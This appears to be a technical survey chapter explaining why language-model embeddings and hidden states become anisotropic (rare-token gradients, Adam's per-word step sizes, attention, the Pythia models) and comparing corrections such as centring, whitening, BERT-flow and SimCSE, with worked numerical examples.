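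∂L/∂e_i = (p_i − 1[i = t]) h

where 1[i = t] is 1 for the target and 0 for every other item. Training moves each embedding against its gradient, so the target's embedding moves towards h, by an amount proportional to 1 − p_t. Every other embedding moves away from h, by an amount proportional to its own probability.

A rare word is almost never the target. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 50,000 vocabulary items a probability of 1/50,000, and a word occurs once in ten million tokens. Over those tokens, the word's embedding gets one pull of size 1 towards a hidden vector, while the pushes away from the hidden vectors at all other positions add up to 200. A word that makes up 1% of the text gets 100,000 such pulls, against pushes that still total about 200.

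Two things limit the effect of this imbalance. The pushes on a rare word point away from many different hidden vectors, so they add up only if those vectors have a direction in common, and largely cancel if the vectors average to zero. The imbalance also shrinks as the model learns which words are rare. Once a word's average predicted probability equals its frequency, the pushes and pulls have the same total size, so the effect should be strongest early in training.

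Gao, He and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019). They trained a transformer to translate English into German and projected its tied embedding table onto two dimensions. The word vectors lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. An LSTM translation model gave a similar result. Word2vec vectors and the output weights of an image classifier were instead spread around the origin. The word2vec vectors probably differ only in degree, since Mimno and Thompson found that skip-gram vectors also lean in a common direction.

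Their theory begins with a word that never occurs in the training text. With everything else in the model fixed, the loss depends on the word's embedding w through

average over k of log(exp(h_k · w) + C_k)

where h_k is the hidden vector at position k and C_k is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all other words. Each term gets smaller as h_k · w falls. If some direction v has a negative inner product with every hidden vector, moving w along v lowers all the terms at once, and the best position for w is infinitely far away. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin.

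Layer normalization makes this condition almost certain to hold. Its output is h_j = g_j z_j + b_j, with learned scales g_j and offsets b_j, and the coordinates of the normalized vector z sum to zero. Dividing each coordinate by its scale and summing gives

Σⱼ h_j / g_j = Σⱼ z_j + Σⱼ b_j / g_j = Σⱼ b_j / g_j

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so all hidden vectors lie in one hyperplane. Unless the sum is zero, this hyperplane does not pass through the origin, so the convex hull of the hidden vectors does not contain the origin.

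However, the plane can pass very close to the origin. With 768 dimensions, all scales equal to 1 and all offsets equal to 0.1, the plane is about 2.8 from the origin, while the hidden vectors have a length of about 28. The shared component then adds only 0.01 to the average cosine. The theorem shows that a never-seen word has a direction to escape in, but gives little information about how strongly real hidden states lean in a common direction.

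Real rare words do occur, if seldom. For these, Gao and colleagues split the loss into a part from sentences without the word and a part from sentences with it, which have a small share ε of the total. If x* is the best embedding for the first part alone and x*_ε the best for the whole, they show that, for small enough ε,

|x* − x*_ε|² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

α measures how sharply the first part curves around its minimum, while β and B limit how irregular and how large the second part can be. The distance goes to zero as ε does. Two rare words are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their best embeddings should be close together. But the result describes the best embedding when the rest of the model is held fixed, whereas real training updates the whole model at once and may never reach that embedding.

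To counteract the clustering, Gao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, the average cosine between all pairs of the N embeddings:

L = L_MLE + (γ / N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŵ_i · ŵ_j

L_MLE is the ordinary loss, ŵ_i is the embedding of word i scaled to length 1, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying out the sum gives a penalty of γ(|m̂|² − 1/N), where m̂ is the mean of the scaled embeddings. The penalty therefore shortens the shared component but does not correct uneven variance around it. It lowered perplexity on the WikiText-2 corpus by 2.0 points. It also raised BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, by 1.08 points from English to German and 0.93 points from German to English.

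These gains show that the penalty is useful, but they don't identify the cause of the clustering. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports a more direct test. It grouped embeddings by word frequency and tracked how they moved early in training, which suggested that the degeneration of rare tokens sets off that of all the others. Freezing only the rare tokens' embeddings during training then made the problem milder across the whole embedding table. This is good evidence that updates to rare tokens contribute to the problem, since freezing removed those updates and left the rest of the training in place.

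Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, dispute that embeddings occupy a narrow cone. At each training step, the embeddings of all non-target words move in the same direction, away from the same hidden vector. They call this the common enemy effect and argue that the steps accumulate into a drift, which gives the embeddings a shared component without making them otherwise alike. Consistent with this, subtracting the mean embedding left the embedding table nearly isotropic by the partition score.

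This account leaves out the size of the steps. The non-target embeddings all move in one direction, but the target embedding moves much farther in the opposite direction.

### The optimizer and the drifting mean

The gradients from any one token add up to zero over the vocabulary:

Σᵢ (p_i − 1[i = t]) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

If three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is the target, their embeddings move by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 times h, multiplied by the learning rate. The mean of the three stays exactly where it was. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this holds at every step of plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. The common enemy effect alone therefore can't move the mean embedding. (It could still raise the average cosine, if many short embeddings of rare words lean one way and a few long ones of common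 words lean the other.)

Most language models train with Adam instead. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step of about

−η m / √v

where η is the learning rate. The division evens out the sizes of the steps. For the output embeddings, however, it also gives each word its own effective learning rate, so the weighted steps no longer have to cancel.

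Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that v is roughly proportional to a word's frequency, with a linear fit explaining 85% of the variation on average. This makes sense because a word gets a large gradient only when it is the target. Otherwise, its gradient is proportional to the small probability the model assigns to it, and contributes little once squared.

Suppose plain gradient descent moves a common word's embedding by +1 along h and a thousand rare words' embeddings by −0.001 each. These moves cancel, so the mean embedding doesn't change. If each rare word is 1,000 times less frequent than the common word, Adam multiplies its step by about √1000, or 32, relative to the common word's step. The rare words' steps then add up to about −32, compared with +1 for the common word, so the mean moves away from h.

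Nothing at the output corrects such a shift. Adding the same vector μ to every output embedding adds μ · h to every score, and the softmax cancels it, so the loss is unchanged. The shift does not push the hidden states either. Their gradient is

∂L/∂h = Σᵢ p_i e_i − e_t

and a vector μ added to every embedding drops out of it, because the probabilities sum to 1. With weight tying, a long mean can still affect the hidden states from below, because every input vector then contains it.

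Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, which replaces each embedding's v with the average of v over the vocabulary. All words then have the same effective learning rate, so the steps cancel again. The rest of the model still uses ordinary Adam. They compared Coupled Adam with ordinary Adam in GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, with three runs each, and in single runs of two larger models. The table gives the mean-norm ratio, the partition score (1 is isotropic) and the loss on held-out text.

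| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean-norm ratio, Adam | Mean-norm ratio, Coupled | Partition score, Adam | Partition score, Coupled | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
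| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Coupled Adam has a large effect on the mean in every model, but its effect on the loss is small and depends on the amount of training. With Coupled Adam, the two larger models had slightly higher loss on the shorter runs and practically the same loss on the longer ones, where a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 between single runs means little.

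Coupled Adam also gave frequent words longer embeddings than rare ones, reversing the pattern under ordinary Adam, where the correlations between frequency and length were −0.41 to −0.66. It raised the correlation between embedding cosines and human similarity ratings in all the models, from 0.05 to 0.57 in the smallest after training on 20 billion tokens and from 0.54 to 0.67 in the largest after 210 billion.

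A second experiment strengthens the causal claim. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model using plain gradient descent with momentum, with a learning rate 300 to 400 times higher to compensate for the absence of Adam's division step. The mean-norm ratio stayed at 0.01 or 0.02. The drift therefore occurred with ordinary Adam but not with either optimizer that makes the updates cancel. After 20 billion tokens, the loss with gradient descent was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for Coupled Adam and 3.03 for ordinary Adam.

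They also varied Coupled Adam's step size. At the largest step size, the partition score fell to 0.01 although the mean-norm ratio was only 0.06, because the score depends on the embeddings' scale, and they had become very long.

Coupled Adam does not remove the drift completely. In the largest model, the mean-norm ratio reached 0.14 after 210 billion tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, since the gradients that reach the embedding table through the input don't have to sum to zero, but they did not test this. Their result is the best-supported explanation of the table's long mean vector. They measured only the table, so the result doesn't show what happens to the average cosine in the middle layers. Adam's apparent role in outlier dimensions is a separate matter, because the important differences in step size there are between coordinates, not words.

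### Attention and the hidden states

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubt that word frequencies can explain why hidden states are anisotropic. They tested models where rare words should matter less or not at all, including some that build their representations from characters or bytes, such as CharacterBERT, CANINE and ByT5. On Wikipedia text, all the character- and byte-based models had a clearly raised average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have the highest values.

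This weakens the rare-word account but doesn't rule it out. Byte values also differ greatly in frequency, and many hardly occur in English text, so a softmax over bytes can push rare bytes away too. Godey and colleagues argue more convincingly that it's unclear why a drift at the output should appear in the layers far below.

They then tested speech and image models. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers also had anisotropic layers, but MiT appeared isotropic throughout, and ViT had low values in all its layers. The convolutional image models, which combine neighbouring patches with fixed filters, were all isotropic except ResNet-50.

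Anisotropy is common in transformers well beyond language, but MiT and ViT show that self-attention does not always produce it. It also occurs in models without self-attention, such as ELMo, where Ethayarajh found raised average cosine similarities in both LSTM layers.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether a shared drift explains the anisotropy. For each model, they correlated each layer's average cosine similarity with the length of its mean vector. The two were related in most subword models, but not in GPT-2, HuBERT or several others, so they concluded that anisotropy does not always come from drift.

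The test can't support this conclusion. The average cosine depends on the mean vector's length relative to the individual vectors, not on its absolute length, so a layer of GPT-2 can have a longer mean vector and still a lower average cosine if its vectors are longer overall. The result also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2023 workshop version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, the test linked anisotropy to drift in some convolutional image models but not in image transformers, while the 2024 version reports roughly the reverse.

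### What a shared direction does to attention

Godey and colleagues tested how attention reacts to a drift, meaning a shift shared by all embeddings, in a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial weights. They fed it 16 sequences of 512 random input embeddings and added the same random vector to every embedding, gradually increasing the vector's length. The average cosine similarity between outputs was always slightly higher than between inputs. Even an untrained block therefore adds a little anisotropy, and a stack of them could add more.

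The attention weights also became sharper as the added vector grew, concentrating on fewer tokens. The attention formula shows why. Each head computes a query W_Q x from the token that is looking and a key W_K y from each token it can look at, and the score of the pair is their inner product, up to a constant factor. If all inputs share a part m, so that x = m + r and y = m + s, then

score = (W_Q m) · (W_K m) + (W_Q r) · (W_K m) + (W_Q m) · (W_K s) + (W_Q r) · (W_K s)

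The first two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax over the keys cancels them. The third term grows with m and depends only on the key. A longer shared part therefore makes all queries favour the same tokens. This resembles an attention sink more than attention that picks out a different word for each query.

The sharpening was weak when the added vector was small. Godey and colleagues note that the cause could also run the other way, with training favouring sharp attention and so producing the drift. To see which came first, they computed the mean query and mean key of every head in the MultiBERTs, retrained versions of BERT with checkpoints saved during training.

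During training, the two means in almost all heads came to point in similar or opposite directions, similar in the first layers and opposite in the last. This is unlikely to be chance, because the cosine of two random vectors in a head's 64 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.125. Over the same period, attention became sharper in every layer. Runs from other random starting points gave similar results.

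Godey and colleagues argue that the alignment of the mean query and the mean key makes sharp attention easier by increasing the inner products of queries and keys. But the product of the two means is the same for all pairs of tokens in a head, so the softmax cancels it however large it gets. For the drift to sharpen attention, the keys must also differ from one another along the direction of the mean query. They may well differ in this way, but the alignment of the means doesn't show it.

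The paper makes a weaker claim in its limitations section than in its title. It describes the findings there as correlations and acknowledges that sharp attention might arise without anisotropic queries and keys. A decisive test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without an easier way to produce sharp attention, then compare their hidden states.

### The isotropic Pythia models

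Machina and Mercer (2024) claimed the opposite in their title, *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their evidence comes from Pythia, a family of GPT-like models from the research group EleutherAI. They used 21 checkpoints saved during training and the models' own training data, which included many rare words that smaller samples leave out.

In the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, the partition score of the output table was between 0.73 and 0.82, compared with a highest score of 0.52 in earlier work on other models. After the final layer normalization, the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B had an average cosine of 0.14. Two occurrences of the same word had an average cosine of 0.50, so the vectors retained much of the information about which word they represented.

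Machina and Mercer relate anisotropy to the offsets b_j of the final normalization, which lengthen the mean vector when they are large. In the large Pythia models, the offsets stayed small throughout training, both in absolute terms and relative to the scales g_j, which grew. In Pythia-70M, which ended up anisotropic, both the offsets and the scales grew.

Isotropy requires more than small offsets, because the mean of h also contains the mean of the normalized vectors z, scaled by g, and this must be short too. In the larger models, the average cosine dropped sharply in the last transformer block, and the final normalization then lowered it further. Machina and Mercer make no claim about whether the normalization causes the isotropy of the output table or the other way round.

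They suspect that the underlying reason is Pythia's separate input and output tables. Comparisons with other models only partly support this. GPT-NeoX-20B, which also has separate tables and a very similar design, ranked second in isotropy, clearly behind the large Pythia models. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M also have separate tables, yet were the most anisotropic of all the models examined. Separate tables may help large models, but something else must also differ. None of these comparisons changed one feature at a time.

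The checkpoints are also evidence against a steady drift. In Pythia-70M, the isotropy of the output table fell sharply at the start of training, recovered, and then began to fall again about a third of the way through, until the table was almost completely anisotropic. In Pythia-6.9B, isotropy declined gradually and settled at about 0.77.

Machina and Mercer explain the late collapse as a self-reinforcing process. While the hidden states point in all directions, the training updates to the embeddings of non-target words largely cancel, but once the hidden states lean one way, the updates add up. The difference between common and rare words could make this process reinforce itself. When the embeddings of rare words lie away from the mean hidden state, the model can make those words less likely by moving the hidden states further in the same direction. This would explain why anisotropy accelerates,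 but it is unknown what starts it in the small models and not in the large ones.

### Do the two titles contradict each other?

The two papers mostly measured different things. Godey and colleagues checked whether the hidden states of any layer were anisotropic. Machina and Mercer call a model isotropic based on its output table and its hidden states after the last normalization. They also found high average cosines in the middle layers of Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, as is usual in recent decoders, so both models are anisotropic by Godey and colleagues' standard.

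The Pythia results refute the claim that training with a softmax over a vocabulary full of rare words must make the output embedding table and the final hidden states anisotropic. The Pythia models had the same kind of objective and the same skewed word frequencies as the other models, and their normalization layer met the conditions of Gao and colleagues' theorem.

Pythia-410M comes closer to contradicting Godey and colleagues. Its similarities stayed relatively low in most layers, with only a gradual rise and fall towards the end. Together with the results for MiT and ViT, this suggests that transformers strongly tend to have anisotropic hidden states, but not as a consequence of their design. The large Pythia models are anisotropic in the middle layers and nearly isotropic at the end, so an explanation based only on the output cannot cover the whole network.

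### Gradients that follow the activations

Most recently, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined how training itself might stretch the cloud of vectors, in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They start from the observation that frequent words have more stable embeddings. They tracked each word's input embedding across checkpoints after the first phase of training and measured its average distance from the centre of its positions at those checkpoints.

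In the decoder models Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so frequent words moved around less. In EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders, the correlation was about −0.2 for the 210-million-parameter model and +0.1 for the 610-million-parameter one. Bernas and colleagues call this a weaker form of the same effect and suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages and its masking of half the tokens could have weakened it. But the larger model's correlation has the wrong sign, so it does not support their claim, even though the model's extreme distances moved slightly in the predicted direction.

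Suppose the vectors near some centre lie on a gently curved sheet. At the centre, tangent directions run along the sheet and normal directions are perpendicular to it. A vector a short distance t from the centre is displaced by about t in the tangent directions, but only by something on the order of t² in the normal directions. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a step of 0.1 along the tangent gives a normal displacement of about 0.005.

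When a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the gradient of the weights is the error signal at the output times x, so training updates the weights only along directions in which the inputs have a component. If the inputs differ by t in tangent directions and t² in normal ones, the tangent directions should get much larger updates when t is small. The layer then responds more strongly to those directions, later errors depend on them more, and residual connections carry the result to later layers. Frequent words should show the strongest bias because their t is small.

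The derivation is suggestive but incomplete. Bernas and colleagues give upper limits for the tangent and normal gradients, then divide one by the other. This doesn't determine the ratio of the gradients themselves, because the tangent gradient could be far below its limit. They also infer how activations spread around a centre from how an embedding moves during training, but a word can have a stable embedding and widely varying hidden states.

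To test the idea, they examined ten models from several families, including Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT. For each chosen token, they found the main directions of its activations in the first 30% of training. They then compared how much of the squared gradient fell in these directions with how much fell in an equal number of directions at right angles to them. A ratio above 1 means more of the squared gradient lies in the directions the activations already occupy.

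Most ratios were far above 1, and they were usually larger early in training. At the input to the last layer, the ratio fell from 64.6 in the first 30% of training to 18.3 in the last 30% for SmolLM2-1.7B, and from 20.6 to 1.6 for EuroBERT-610M. At the embedding stage of Pythia-1B, it fell from about 4 million to 3,900. Bernas and colleagues infer that anisotropy forms mainly early in training and that later, smaller updates preserve it.

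This method makes high ratios almost unavoidable. The analysed gradient is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by a mean-centred activation. Even random error signals would give a larger gradient in directions where the activations vary more, and the tangent directions are by definition the ones where they vary most. The experiment confirms that gradients follow the activations, which the formula already implies, but it doesn't test whether curvature or word frequency plays any role.

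A further test removed the tangent directions from the gradient and measured the isotropy of the remainder with a variant of IsoScore. This usually raised isotropy more than removing the same number of normal directions. There were exceptions late in training, and in the last layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, removing the tangent directions lowered isotropy by 2.5% and 2.8%. These results are for the gradients, and no intervention showed that weakening this bias makes the representations themselves more isotropic.

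If the mechanism operates, it explains uneven variance but not a long mean vector, because the analysis subtracts the mean activation from the start. It could help explain the nearly flat cloud in the middle of Qwen3-8B, but not the high average cosine in the same layer. It also doesn't predict which directions will dominate. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that their account is local, applies to early training, and does not explain how the loss later strengthens some directions more than others.

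## Methods that make the space more isotropic

Some methods make vectors more isotropic by transforming them after the model has computed them, which leaves the model unchanged. Others change the training, as the cosine penalty and Coupled Adam do for the embedding table. Most of the methods below were designed for sentence vectors. Researchers usually make a sentence vector by averaging its token vectors, then compare sentence vectors by cosine similarity.

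Four points in the plane are enough to show what the simpler corrections do:

A = (14, 12), B = (12, 14), C = (8, 6), D = (6, 8)

All six pairs have a cosine of at least 0.96, so the cloud is highly anisotropic by that measure.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring subtracts the mean μ of a set of vectors from each vector in the set. It takes one pass over the data and requires storing only μ, which is also subtracted from new vectors.

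The mean of the four points is (10, 10), so centring moves them to (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). The cosine of A and B falls from 0.988 to 0.8. Before centring, A and C had the highest cosine, 0.998, because they lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. But they are on opposite sides of the mean, so centring lowers their cosine to −0.8. Centring can therefore reverse which pairs count as similar, as well as stretch a compressed scale.

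The mean μ depends on the sample. If text from a different source has vectors with a different mean, subtracting the old μ leaves the difference between the two means in every new vector. Centring also doesn't correct uneven variance, which is why it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where Timkey and van Schijndel needed standardization.

### All-but-the-top

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, went a step further with static embeddings. In the five sets of English vectors they measured, the mean vector was between a quarter and just over half as long as the average word vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions still held much of the variance, about ten out of 300. Their method has three steps:

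1. Subtract the mean from every vector, which gives ṽ = v − μ.
2. Compute the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on of the centred vectors.
3. Subtract from each vector its projection onto the top D components: v′ = ṽ − Σᵢ (uᵢ · ṽ) uᵢ, where i runs from 1 to D.

They recommend a D of about d/100 for vectors with d dimensions, which is 3 for 300 dimensions and about 8 for BERT's 768. (The formula printed in the paper has the uncentred v inside the inner product. Taken literally, that would give all the vectors a new shared offset whenever the mean has a component along uᵢ.)

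Mu and Viswanath discard the strongest directions in their word vectors, whereas dimensionality reduction normally discards the weakest. They found that the top two components largely encode word frequency, which could make two words look similar because they are both rare.

The partition score, which is 1 for an isotropic space, rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. Over seven datasets, agreement with human ratings of word pairs (rank correlation times 100) rose by an average of about 1 point for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. GloVe's score fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one dataset, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent across all seven.

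Removing the top D components also deletes whatever else they encode, and the best D varies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, tested a version of this method on BERT's last layer. They used STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The correlation with the ratings was 47.3 for unmodified vectors, 51.8 without the top direction and 60.4 without the top ten. Standardizing the coordinates and removing six directions gave 63.5.

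### Whitening

Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them the same variance. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, applied it to BERT. With the N sentence vectors written as rows, the procedure is:

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix S = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ(xᵢ − μ).
2. Decompose S as UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances along them.
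3. Set W = UΛ^(−1/2) and replace every vector x by x̃ = (x − μ)W.

Multiplying by U rotates the cloud so that its principal components become the coordinate axes. Multiplying by Λ^(−1/2) then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Multiplying by W turns the covariance matrix into WᵀSW, and because UᵀU is the identity matrix I,

WᵀSW = Λ^(−1/2) UᵀU Λ UᵀU Λ^(−1/2) = Λ^(−1/2) Λ Λ^(−1/2) = I

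Every coordinate now has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. Some papers, such as *WhiteningBERT* (2021), leave out the factor 1/N. This rescales all the vectors equally, so it doesn't affect cosines.

For the four points, both coordinates have variance 10 and their covariance is 8. The principal components are the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 with variance 18 and (1, −1)/√2 with variance 2. After centring, A is (4, 2), which has coordinates 6/√2 and 2/√2 along these diagonals. Dividing these by the standard deviations, √18 and √2, gives (1, 1). The same steps take B to (1, −1), C to (−1, 1) and D to (−1, −1), so the four points become the corners of a square.

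| Pair | Original cosine | Mean subtracted | Top component also removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.988 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.998 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| A, D | 0.976 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, C | 0.976 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B, D | 0.998 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C, D | 0.960 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

All three corrections lower the average cosine from 0.98 to −1/3, but the point most similar to A depends on the correction. It is B after centring and C after removing the top component, while B and C tie after whitening. Making a space more isotropic therefore doesn't determine which vectors should be close together. Judging which correction is better requires an outside standard, such as human ratings.

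Su and colleagues justify whitening by pointing out that the usual cosine formula is only valid for coordinates in an orthonormal basis, one whose axes have unit length and meet at right angles. They suggest that BERT's vectors are in some other basis and that isotropy is a sign of an orthonormal one. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. The covariance matrix provides no evidence that a low-variance direction matters as much for meaning as a high-variance one.

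Whitening can easily do harm because it amplifies weak directions. A direction with variance 0.01 gets multiplied by 10, and if it holds mostly noise, that noise then counts as much as any other direction. Keeping only the first k columns of W avoids this by dropping the weakest directions, and it also gives vectors with fewer dimensions. With 256 of BERT's 768 dimensions, the average score over seven similarity datasets was 67.7, compared with 67.6 using all 768. Su and colleagues report better results for other values of k, but they chose those values by comparing scores on the test data.

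Small samples are a more serious problem. Whitening turns any three points in the plane that do not lie on a line into an equilateral triangle, so all their pairwise cosines become −0.5. Likewise, whitening d + 1 points in d dimensions makes all their pairwise cosines equal. Whitening 769 BERT sentence vectors using only those sentences could therefore erase every difference in similarity among them. With fewer sentences, some variances are zero and W does not exist. The sample has to be much larger than the number of dimensions. Beyond that, the method needs only one pass over the data, one matrix of about 590,000 numbers for BERT, and one matrix multiplication for each new vector.

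### Corrections within clusters

A single mean and a single set of components may suit a layer badly if its vectors form clusters with different dominant directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar's *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* therefore divides the vectors into clusters and applies the all-but-the-top procedure to each one, subtracting the cluster's mean and removing its top principal components. Clustering takes extra computation, and the method has to store a mean and several components for every cluster. Each new vector must also be assigned to a cluster before it can be corrected.

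Subtracting cluster means can make similar vectors dissimilar if they lie on opposite sides of the border between two clusters. Suppose the clusters have means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the points (1.9, 1) and (2.1, 1) fall on different sides of the border. Their cosine is 0.999. Subtracting the cluster means leaves the first point where it was and moves the second to (−1.9, 1), which lowers the cosine to −0.57. The subtraction also removes the distance between the clusters, which may have been informative, for instance if the clusters differed in topic.

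### BERT-flow

Whitening standardizes the mean and covariance of the vectors, but their distribution can still be irregular. Li and colleagues instead trained a network to map BERT's sentence vectors to a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction and densest at the origin. They had found that BERT's input embeddings for rare words lie farther from the origin and from their neighbours than those for common words. They argued that this leaves sparse regions where a vector's meaning is poorly defined, and that averaged sentence vectors can fall in these regions.

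The network is a normalizing flow, meaning an invertible function whose effect on volume is easy to compute. It maps a sentence vector u to a new vector z, and training maximizes the average over all sentences of

log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂u|

where p is the density of the standard Gaussian. The first term is larger when z is close to the origin, so on its own it would shrink the whole cloud to a point. The second term measures how much the map expands space around u, which prevents the collapse. In one dimension, with z = a(u − μ) and standard deviation σ, the objective is −a²σ²/2 + log a plus a constant. It is highest at a = 1/σ, which gives z a variance of 1. More generally, whitening is the best that any linear map can do on this objective, so BERT-flow is a non-linear extension of whitening.

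The flow consists of many simple steps. The main one splits the coordinates of a vector into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + g(x₁)

where g is a small neural network. Subtracting g(y₁) from y₂ reverses the step, however complicated g is. Other steps rescale the coordinates or shuffle them, so that different coordinates get changed each time. BERT's own weights stay fixed.

Li and colleagues stress that an invertible map, unlike removing components, loses no information. But the objective depends only on the overall distribution of z and on how the map changes volumes, and these do not determine which sentences end up close together. For example, one could rotate each point in a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. The cloud would stay exactly Gaussian and all areas would be preserved, but points that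 had been in the same direction could end up in opposite directions. The method must therefore work partly because the network tends to learn milder changes.

The flow reduced BERT's excessive reliance on shared wording, which is a problem for pairs such as "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant". On STS-B's validation set, BERT's cosines had a correlation of −0.50 with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, while human ratings had a correlation of only −0.25. After the flow, the correlation for BERT's cosines was −0.28.

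BERT-flow requires training a second network and running it on every new sentence vector. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), a review, cites one report that BERT-flow took 4.2 times as long per training epoch. It cites another that BERT-flow did worse than plain BERT averages on one benchmark when Euclidean distance replaced cosine similarity.

### Contrastive training with SimCSE

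Contrastive training changes the model itself so that it gives two versions of the same sentence (a positive pair) similar vectors and other sentences (negatives) different ones. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) makes the positive pair simply by running the same sentence through BERT twice.

The two vectors differ because of dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random 10% of certain values inside the network to zero. Each pass draws a new random set. For a batch of N sentences, let hᵢ and hᵢ′ be the two vectors of sentence i. Its loss is

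lossᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ]

where j runs over all N sentences, including i. The temperature τ, set to 0.05, determines how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in cosine. The formula amounts to a multiple-choice question in which the model has to pick out the second copy of sentence i from the whole batch.

With N = 64 and a positive pair at a cosine of 0.9, the loss is about 3.2 if all the negatives are at 0.85, 0.15 if they are at 0.6, and 0.0004 if they are at 0.3. When a model's vectors share a long mean vector, unrelated sentences have almost the same cosine as the positive pair, so the loss is high and training pushes their vectors apart.

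Gao, Yao and Chen trained BERT in this way for one pass over a million Wikipedia sentences. They used the top-layer vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of its input as the sentence vector. The correlation with human ratings on STS-B's development set was 82.5. It fell to 75.9 when the second copy lacked one word, to 71.1 without dropout, and to 43.6 when both copies had the same random set of zeros.

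In the last two cases the vectors of a positive pair are identical, so their cosine is always 1 and training can lower the loss only by moving them away from the negatives. Both versions spread the vectors out, but the model stopped placing sentences with similar meanings close together.

A supervised version of SimCSE uses natural language inference (NLI) datasets, in which people wrote sentences that follow from or contradict a given sentence. The given sentence and one that follows from it form a positive pair, and one that contradicts it serves as an additional, especially difficult negative.

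### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain what a loss of this kind does. They scale all vectors to length 1 and define two quantities, both of which should be low. In the version that Gao, Yao and Chen use, they are

alignment = average of |x − x⁺|² over positive pairs (x, x⁺)

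uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2|x − y|²) over random pairs (x, y)

For vectors of length 1, |x − y|² is 2 − 2 cos(x, y). The uniformity is 0 if all vectors are identical and about −3.99 if they are spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions. It is −0.69 if half of them point one way and half the opposite way. The average cosine is 0 in both of the last two cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Wang and Isola avoid average inner products for the same reason.

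They prove that as the number of negatives M grows, the contrastive loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) · average of cos(x, x⁺) + average over x of log( average over y of exp(cos(x, y)/τ) )

The first term is lowest when the two vectors of every positive pair coincide. The second is lowest when the vectors are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, if the model can achieve that. The exponential gives close negatives the most weight. At τ = 0.05, a negative at a cosine of 0.6 counts about 400 times as much as one at 0.3. The loss therefore spreads out local clusters as well as shortening the mean vector. On a finite dataset, perfect alignment and a perfectly even spread cannot both be achieved, because perfect alignment gives all versions of a sentence the same vector, and a finite number of vectors cannot cover the sphere evenly.

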